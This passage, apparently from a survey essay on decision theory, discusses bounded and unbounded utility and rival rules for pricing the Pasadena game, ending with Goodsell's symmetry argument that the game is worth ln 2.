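The first gamble has the higher expected utility because, near the upper bound on utility, the other 99n lives add less utility than a chocolate bar does, and Goodsell finds this ranking ridiculous.

Aumann's argument has a counterpart against bounded utility, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years and is only 0.1% less likely to work, and he keeps repeating the offer. After 50,000 trades she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years. If she maximises expected value and the value of extra years is unbounded, she should accept some gamble like this last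 one, which Aumann thought no rational agent would do. If their value is bounded, she must at some point refuse a trade, however many years it adds, to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas find both results implausible for many kinds of goods. They are especially sceptical of a lower bound, since further years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. The Pasadena game needs a lower bound as much as an upper one, because with unlimited disutility its losses could still add up to minus infinity.

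### An independent case against unbounded utility

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, are unimpressed by the usual arguments for bounded utility, including Sprenger and Heesen's appeal to psychological realism. They doubt that people's utilities are bounded, and add that decision theory should also cover merely possible agents with rational preferences. They also distrust intuitions about the St Petersburg game, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

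Sprenger and Heesen argue that unbounded utility can make a person's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose Lin values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a second St Petersburg game, played with a different coin. Making the swap requires a $50 trip, which the $100 more than covers, so she sets out. On the stranger's doorstep, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading. She would have done the same whatever finite amount the other ticket had paid. She still has her original ticket, but $50 less than if she had stayed at home.

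Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has finitely or countably many possible answers, each with a positive probability. If an agent would find B at least as good as A whichever answer she learned, the principle requires her to find B at least as good as A now. If she would also strictly prefer B after learning some of the answers, she must strictly prefer it now. Lin would prefer her own ticket whichever result of the stranger's game she learned, and the stranger's ticket whichever result of her own game she learned. The principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible. The finite version, due to Leonard Savage, is central to standard decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for it, such as avoiding sure losses and never paying to avoid information, support the countable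 version almost as well.

This argument suits Sprenger and Heesen's purposes better than psychological realism does, because it applies to ideal agents. But it doesn't establish that all utilities are bounded real numbers. The principle rules out endless sequences of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. It still allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. For example, an agent may prefer any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park. The difference hardly matters for money, because the principle does require a bounded value function if no sum is infinitely better than another.

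Russell and Isaacs end with doubts about their own principle. They discuss a Methuselah who would prefer any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, to a sure dollar, as long as the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem perfectly sensible to them. But if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, his utility must be unbounded, and he can then get into the same trouble as Lin. They aren't sure what to think. Goodsell instead keeps unbounded utility and gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

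## Choosing a rule when utility is unbounded

An agent who keeps unbounded utility needs a rule other than expected value to price the Pasadena game. To assess a candidate rule, we need to know what price it gives the game, whether it ranks the Altadena game higher, and whether it avoids Sprenger and Heesen's objection that the price depends on an arbitrary choice of which outcomes to ignore.

The most cautious candidate uses only stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of a payoff above x, for every x, and a higher probability for some x. This rule takes every outcome into account and ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, even if the games use different coins. But it doesn't set a price for the Pasadena game. *Exceeding Expectations* points out that neither the game nor a sure $100 dominates the other, so the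 agent may choose either. The same is true of any sure sum, because the game has some chance of paying more and some chance of paying less.

Any option with a nonzero chance of leading to a Pasadena game also has no expected value. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, thinks this problem could extend to every choice we make. Vallentyne and Lauwers discuss someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food when each carries some chance of a Pasadena game. Pricing the game at ln 2 dollars removes the problem, because a one-in-a-million chance of it then adds less than a ten-thousandth of a cent to the value of a meal.

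### Alexander's objection about single plays

Alexander (2011) also criticized the weak expectation in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, published in the same issue of *Mind* as Sprenger and Heesen's paper. Alexander used a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of the value of a single play, and concluded that agents shouldn't price single plays by it without considering further information.

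A game that raises this worry is easy to construct. Adding $1,000 × 2^40, about $1.1 quadrillion, to the Pasadena game's payoff for a first heads on toss 40 raises the weak expectation by exactly $1,000, to $1,000.69. The chance that this addition changes what a single play pays is about one in 1.1 trillion.

Ordinary expected value has the same feature, so this example gives a risk-neutral agent no reason to abandon the weak expectation in particular. But it makes Easwaran's step from many plays to one harder to accept, so a defender of ln 2 as the price would do better with an argument that doesn't depend on repeated play.

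### Principal values

Easwaran returned to the problem in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014). The principal value of a gamble is the number that its truncated expected values approach as the cutoff grows, with the same cutoff for gains and losses. To have a weak expectation, a gamble must have a principal value, and its very large payoffs must be sufficiently improbable. If it has a weak expectation, the two values are equal. The principal value is ln 2 for the Pasadena game and 1 + ln 2 for the Altadena game. The Arroyo game also has a principal value of ln 2, although it has no weak expectation.

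This definition does not refer to repeated play, but it uses the symmetric truncation that Sprenger and Heesen questioned. It gives no reason why the two cutoffs should match.

Easwaran, in a passage that Goodsell quotes, adds a constraint that might seem to provide a way to choose a rule. Utility has no fixed zero or unit, so adding a constant to every payoff should add the same constant to the gamble's value, and multiplying every payoff by a positive number should multiply its value by that number. Principal values can violate this constraint. In the symmetric St Petersburg game, gains and losses of 2^k dollars cancel, so the principal value is 0. If we raise every payoff by $1, the truncated expected value approaches $1 for most cutoffs, but it drops to about 50 cents whenever the cutoff lies between a loss of 2^k − 1 and a gain of 2^k + 1. The raised game therefore has no principal value,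 although the constraint requires it to be worth $1.

However, the constraint still allows uneven truncation of the Pasadena game. If the agent truncates losses at T and gains at T², her price is 1.5 ln 2, or about $1.04. Doubling every payoff doubles her price, and adding a dollar to every payoff raises it by a dollar.

Her rule does go wrong when gains and losses are swapped. In the mirror image of the Pasadena game, the player pays on odd tosses and wins on even ones. This game should be worth −$1.04 to her, but her rule gives −0.5 ln 2, about −$0.35. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two games she plays. Every gain in this combined gamble is matched by an equally probable loss of the same size, but her rule prices the gamble at 35 cents. This is a reason to reject her cutoffs if we accept that a gamble and its mirror image must have opposite values.

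In *Value without absolute convergence*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011) had tried to justify even-handedness differently. They plotted each outcome by its probability and payoff and added up the outcomes inside an expanding region. The region had to be convex, so that it had no holes or gaps, and symmetric, so that it couldn't expand further toward gains than toward losses. Every permitted way of expanding the region gives ln 2 for the Pasadena game.

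Sprenger and Heesen found that splitting each gain in the Pasadena game into many less probable gains of nearly the same size changes the result. Some permitted regions then give a value of ln 2 and others half that, so they held that the modified game is worth between 35 and 69 cents. Its weak expectation is still ln 2, and they concluded that the weak expectation doesn't always determine a gamble's value. They called the appeal to the natural order of probabilities and payoffs the weakest aspect of their approach and admitted that they had no compelling argument for it.

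### Comparing gambles by their differences

Mark Colyvan's Relative Expectation Theory (2008) compares two gambles without first pricing either. For each possible result of the coin tosses, we subtract one gamble's payoff from the other's, and take the expected value of the differences. The Altadena game always pays $1 more than the Pasadena game on the same coin, so the expected difference is $1 and the agent can rank the Altadena game higher without ignoring any possible outcome. But the theory doesn't price the Pasadena game, because the difference between its payoff and a sure sum has no expected value. It also doesn't rank the two games if each uses its own coin, because the probability-weighted gains and losses then both sum to infinity.

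Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, later conceded that Colyvan's theory doesn't solve all the relevant problems, and said the same of Paul Bartha's rival relative utility theory. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, develops Colyvan's approach so that only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, not which coin produces them. For example, if we line up the payoffs of the Pasadena and Altadena games from worst to best, whichever coins they use, each Altadena payoff is $1 higher than the corresponding Pasadena payoff. Meacham's theory respects stochastic dominance, so it ranks the Altadena game higher. For further cases it also draws on *Principal Values and Weak Expectations*, and in those cases it still needs a reason for even-handed truncation.

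By 2014, Vallentyne and Lauwers had come to accept the Weak Expectation Rule, and they combined it with Colyvan's approach. They cite Sprenger and Heesen in a footnote for further discussion but don't answer the objection. Under their rule, if the difference between two gambles has a weak expectation of n dollars, the first is worth n dollars more than the second. The rule therefore values the Altadena game at exactly $1 more than the Pasadena game, even when the two games use separate coins, because the average difference over many plays is very probably close to $1. It also prices the Pasadena game at ln 2, because that is the weak expectation of the difference between playing and receiving nothing.

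Vallentyne and Lauwers hold that claims about a gamble's value must rest on its long-run averages. They therefore don't need to assume that improbable outcomes may be ignored, the assumption that Sprenger and Heesen attack. However, their view relies on drawing conclusions about a single play from averages over many plays, a step that Alexander questions.

### A game that is worth between $0 and $1

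Vallentyne and Lauwers also extend the rule to gambles whose averages stay within limits without settling on a single number. They give such a gamble an interval of values, from a to b. The lower end, a, is the highest number such that, for every positive margin, the probability that the average of n plays is above a minus that margin tends to 1 as n grows. The upper end, b, is the lowest number such that, for every positive margin, the probability that the average is below b plus that margin tends to 1.

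In their example, the probabilities and payoff sizes are those of the Pasadena game, but the signs are different. Each payoff has the same sign as the one before it, unless that would take the truncated expected value below 0 or above 1, in which case the sign flips. The weighted payoffs begin

1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 − …

The running total falls to 0.17 at toss 3, rises to 0.93 at toss 7, falls to 0.02 at toss 18, rises to 0.99 at toss 48, and falls to 0.01 at toss 129. The swings never stop, because the sum of 1/k from any point onwards is infinite. Each swing ends at roughly 2.7 times the toss number where the previous one ended. The average payoff per play would centre on roughly 99 cents over about 6 trillion plays, but on roughly 1 cent over about 5 × 10^36 plays.

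The game has no weak expectation, but its interval runs from $0 to $1. An agent who follows the extended rule would therefore swap a ticket for $2, but the interval doesn't determine whether she should swap it for 50 cents. Both ends of the Pasadena game's interval are ln 2, its weak expectation.

The example also shows how much the Weak Expectation Rule depends on very improbable outcomes, which makes it very different from a rule that ignores them. We could follow the Pasadena game for the first 1,000 tosses and then choose signs that keep the total swinging between 0 and 1. The two games would differ with a probability of less than 10^−300, but only the original would have a weak expectation.

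### Gambles played in stages

Vallentyne finds the Weak Expectation Rule compelling in general, but Lauwers finds it compelling only for single-stage gambles.

A two-stage version of the Pasadena game shows what can go wrong. The organiser tosses the coin in private and then gives the player one of infinitely many numbered envelopes. Envelope 1 means that the first heads came on toss 1, 2 or 3, envelope 2 that it came on toss 4, 5 or 7, envelope 3 that it came on toss 6, 9 or 11, and so on. Each envelope covers two gains and one loss. The player can keep the envelope and receive the payoff, or sell it for its expected value, which is about 95 cents for envelope 1 and 91 cents for envelope 2.

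Each envelope is an ordinary gamble with three possible payoffs, so a risk-neutral agent doesn't mind whether she keeps or sells it. But if she plans to sell whichever envelope she gets, she faces a gamble with an ordinary expected value of 1.5 ln 2, about $1.04. If she plans to keep it, she faces the Pasadena game, which is worth 69 cents under the Weak Expectation Rule. She therefore values the plan to sell 35 cents more than the plan to keep, although she knows she won't care which she does once she has the envelope.

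If each envelope instead covers one gain and four losses, taken in order, the plan to sell has an expected value of 0. So the order of addition matters again, even though the agent ignores no outcome. This problem affects any rule that gives the Pasadena game a single price. To keep a price of ln 2, the agent has to accept that infinitely many fair exchanges, one for each envelope, can together change a gamble's value.

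### Goodsell's symmetry argument

Goodsell derives ln 2 without repeated play or truncation, from two affine symmetry principles:

- **Positive Affine Invariance:** if we multiply every payoff in two gambles by the same positive number, add the same constant to every payoff, or do both, their ranking stays the same.
- **Negative Affine Anti-Invariance:** if we do this with a negative multiplier, the ranking reverses.

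The symmetry principles are stronger than the familiar point that we can measure utility on different scales, because they concern gambles with different outcomes, while a change of scale only relabels the same outcomes. They imply that a gamble whose gains and losses match perfectly is worth 0, since it is its own mirror image.

Goodsell combines them with five more standard assumptions:

- The agent can rank any two gambles, and her rankings are transitive.
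- Mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change their ranking (Independence).
- The agent ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, and every real number is the utility of some outcome.
- A gamble that stochastically dominates another is better.
- If each gamble in a sequence is at least as good as B, and the expected absolute difference between those gambles and A shrinks to zero, then A is at least as good as B (L1 Continuity).

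A simpler gamble shows how the symmetries can set a price. The alternating St Petersburg game pays (−2)^k dollars when the first heads comes on toss k, so the possible outcomes are a loss of $2, a gain of $4, a loss of $8, and so on. It has neither a weak expectation nor a principal value. But it is equivalent to an even chance of losing $2 or playing the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. If it is worth v, then v = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2v), so v is −1/2. This calculation assumes that the game has a price, but Goodsell's proof doesn't. If the game were better than a sure loss of 50 cents, then the game with payoffs multiplied by −2 would be worse than a sure gain of $1. An even chance of losing $2 or playing that multiplied game would then be worse than a sure loss of 50 cents. But that even chance is equivalent to the original game, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows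 that the game can't be worse than a sure loss of 50 cents.

For the Pasadena game, Goodsell introduces the Highland Park game, which has the same gains but larger losses.

| First heads on toss | Pasadena payoff (dollars) | Highland Park payoff (dollars) | Highland Park payoff × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | +2.67 | +2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | −4 | −5.33 | −1/3 |
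| 5 | +6.40 | +6.40 | +1/5 |
| 6 | −10.67 | −12.80 | −1/5 |

The Pasadena game is better than the Highland Park game by 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/30 + … in expected value. Because these terms are all positive, they add up to ln 2 in any order. Goodsell proves that his axioms imply Colyvan's rule for comparing gambles by differences, so the Pasadena game is worth exactly ln 2 more than the Highland Park game.

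We still have to show that the Highland Park game is worth 0. Cancelling its weighted payoffs in pairs would again favor one order of addition, so the proof instead uses a gamble Q. This gamble contains only the Highland Park gains, with their probabilities multiplied by 3/2 so that they sum to 1.

1. Each Highland Park loss is twice as large as the gain before it and half as probable. The game is therefore a 2/3 chance of Q and a 1/3 chance of −2Q, which is Q with every payoff multiplied by −2.
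2. Compare Q with a 1/4 chance of 4Q and a 3/4 chance of nothing. If we match their payoffs in order of size, Q gains $1.50 in expected value from its smallest payoff and loses $1.50 over all the others. The expected difference is 0, so the two gambles are equally good.
3. Now compare Q with an even chance of 2Q or nothing. If Q were better, then doubling both gambles and mixing each with an even chance of nothing would preserve the ranking. The even chance of 2Q would then be better than the 1/4 chance of 4Q, which is as good as Q. Q would be better than itself, which is impossible. Q can't be worse either, by the same reasoning, so the two are equally good.
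4. In the Highland Park game, replace the 2/3 chance of Q with a 1/3 chance of 2Q and a 1/3 chance of nothing. The result has equal chances of 2Q, −2Q and nothing. Its gains and losses match exactly, so it is worth 0.

The Pasadena game is therefore worth ln 2, and the Altadena game is worth $1 more. The candidate rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Price of the Pasadena game | Altadena game ranked higher? | Basis for avoiding arbitrary choices |
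|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | None | Yes | Ignores nothing |
| Colyvan's relative expectations | None | Yes, on the same coin | Ignores nothing |
| Principal value | $0.69 | Yes | Equal cutoffs, by definition |
| Vallentyne and Lauwers | $0.69 | Yes | Long-run averages |
| Goodsell | $0.69 | Yes | Symmetry of gains and losses |

Goodsell reports that Hájek has identified five other proposals that agree with the weak expectation in pricing the game at ln 2, and calls this a "hexangulation" argument for the price. The agreement supports the price less strongly if the proposals all rely on the assumption that gains and losses deserve equal treatment. Goodsell states that assumption explicitly and defends it as a principle about all gambles.

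### What a critic could reject

Followers of Sprenger and Heesen would first object to the assumption that every real number is the utility of some outcome, which makes utility unbounded. That objection won't persuade a reader who already rejects bounded utility.

Such a reader could instead deny that an agent can rank any two gambles. Step 3 needs the assumption that she can, because otherwise Q and the even chance of 2Q might be incomparable, and the proof would stop there. Denying it is natural for anyone who thinks that the Pasadena game has no price, but it gives no guidance to an agent who has to choose.

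A critic could also reject the negative symmetry principle on the grounds that it merely restates the demand for even-handedness. This position is consistent, since Goodsell proves that neither symmetry principle follows from the other assumptions, even with the Weak Expectation Rule added. But expected value already treats gains and losses symmetrically wherever it exists, so the critic would need to explain why the symmetry should fail only in gambles without an expected value. Goodsell is therefore in a better position than someone who merely insists on equal cutoffs.

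Independence can also be challenged, and every step of the proof that replaces one part of a mixture with another relies on it. Wilkinson's *Flummoxing expectations* proposes Invariant Value Theory, an extension of expected utility theory that violates Independence. The paper also proves that a theory can keep Independence for every gamble only by giving up other conditions that, taken together, look no less plausible.

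The envelopes pose a further problem for Goodsell's price. His version of Independence lets the agent swap one part of a two-part mixture for something equally good. By repeating this, she can swap any finite number of parts. If she could swap infinitely many at once, she could replace every envelope with its expected value and get $1.04 from one set and $0 from the other. Goodsell therefore has to limit her to finitely many substitutions. Agents with bounded utility don't need this restriction, because they can replace every envelope with a sure sum of equal utility without changing the game's expected utility.
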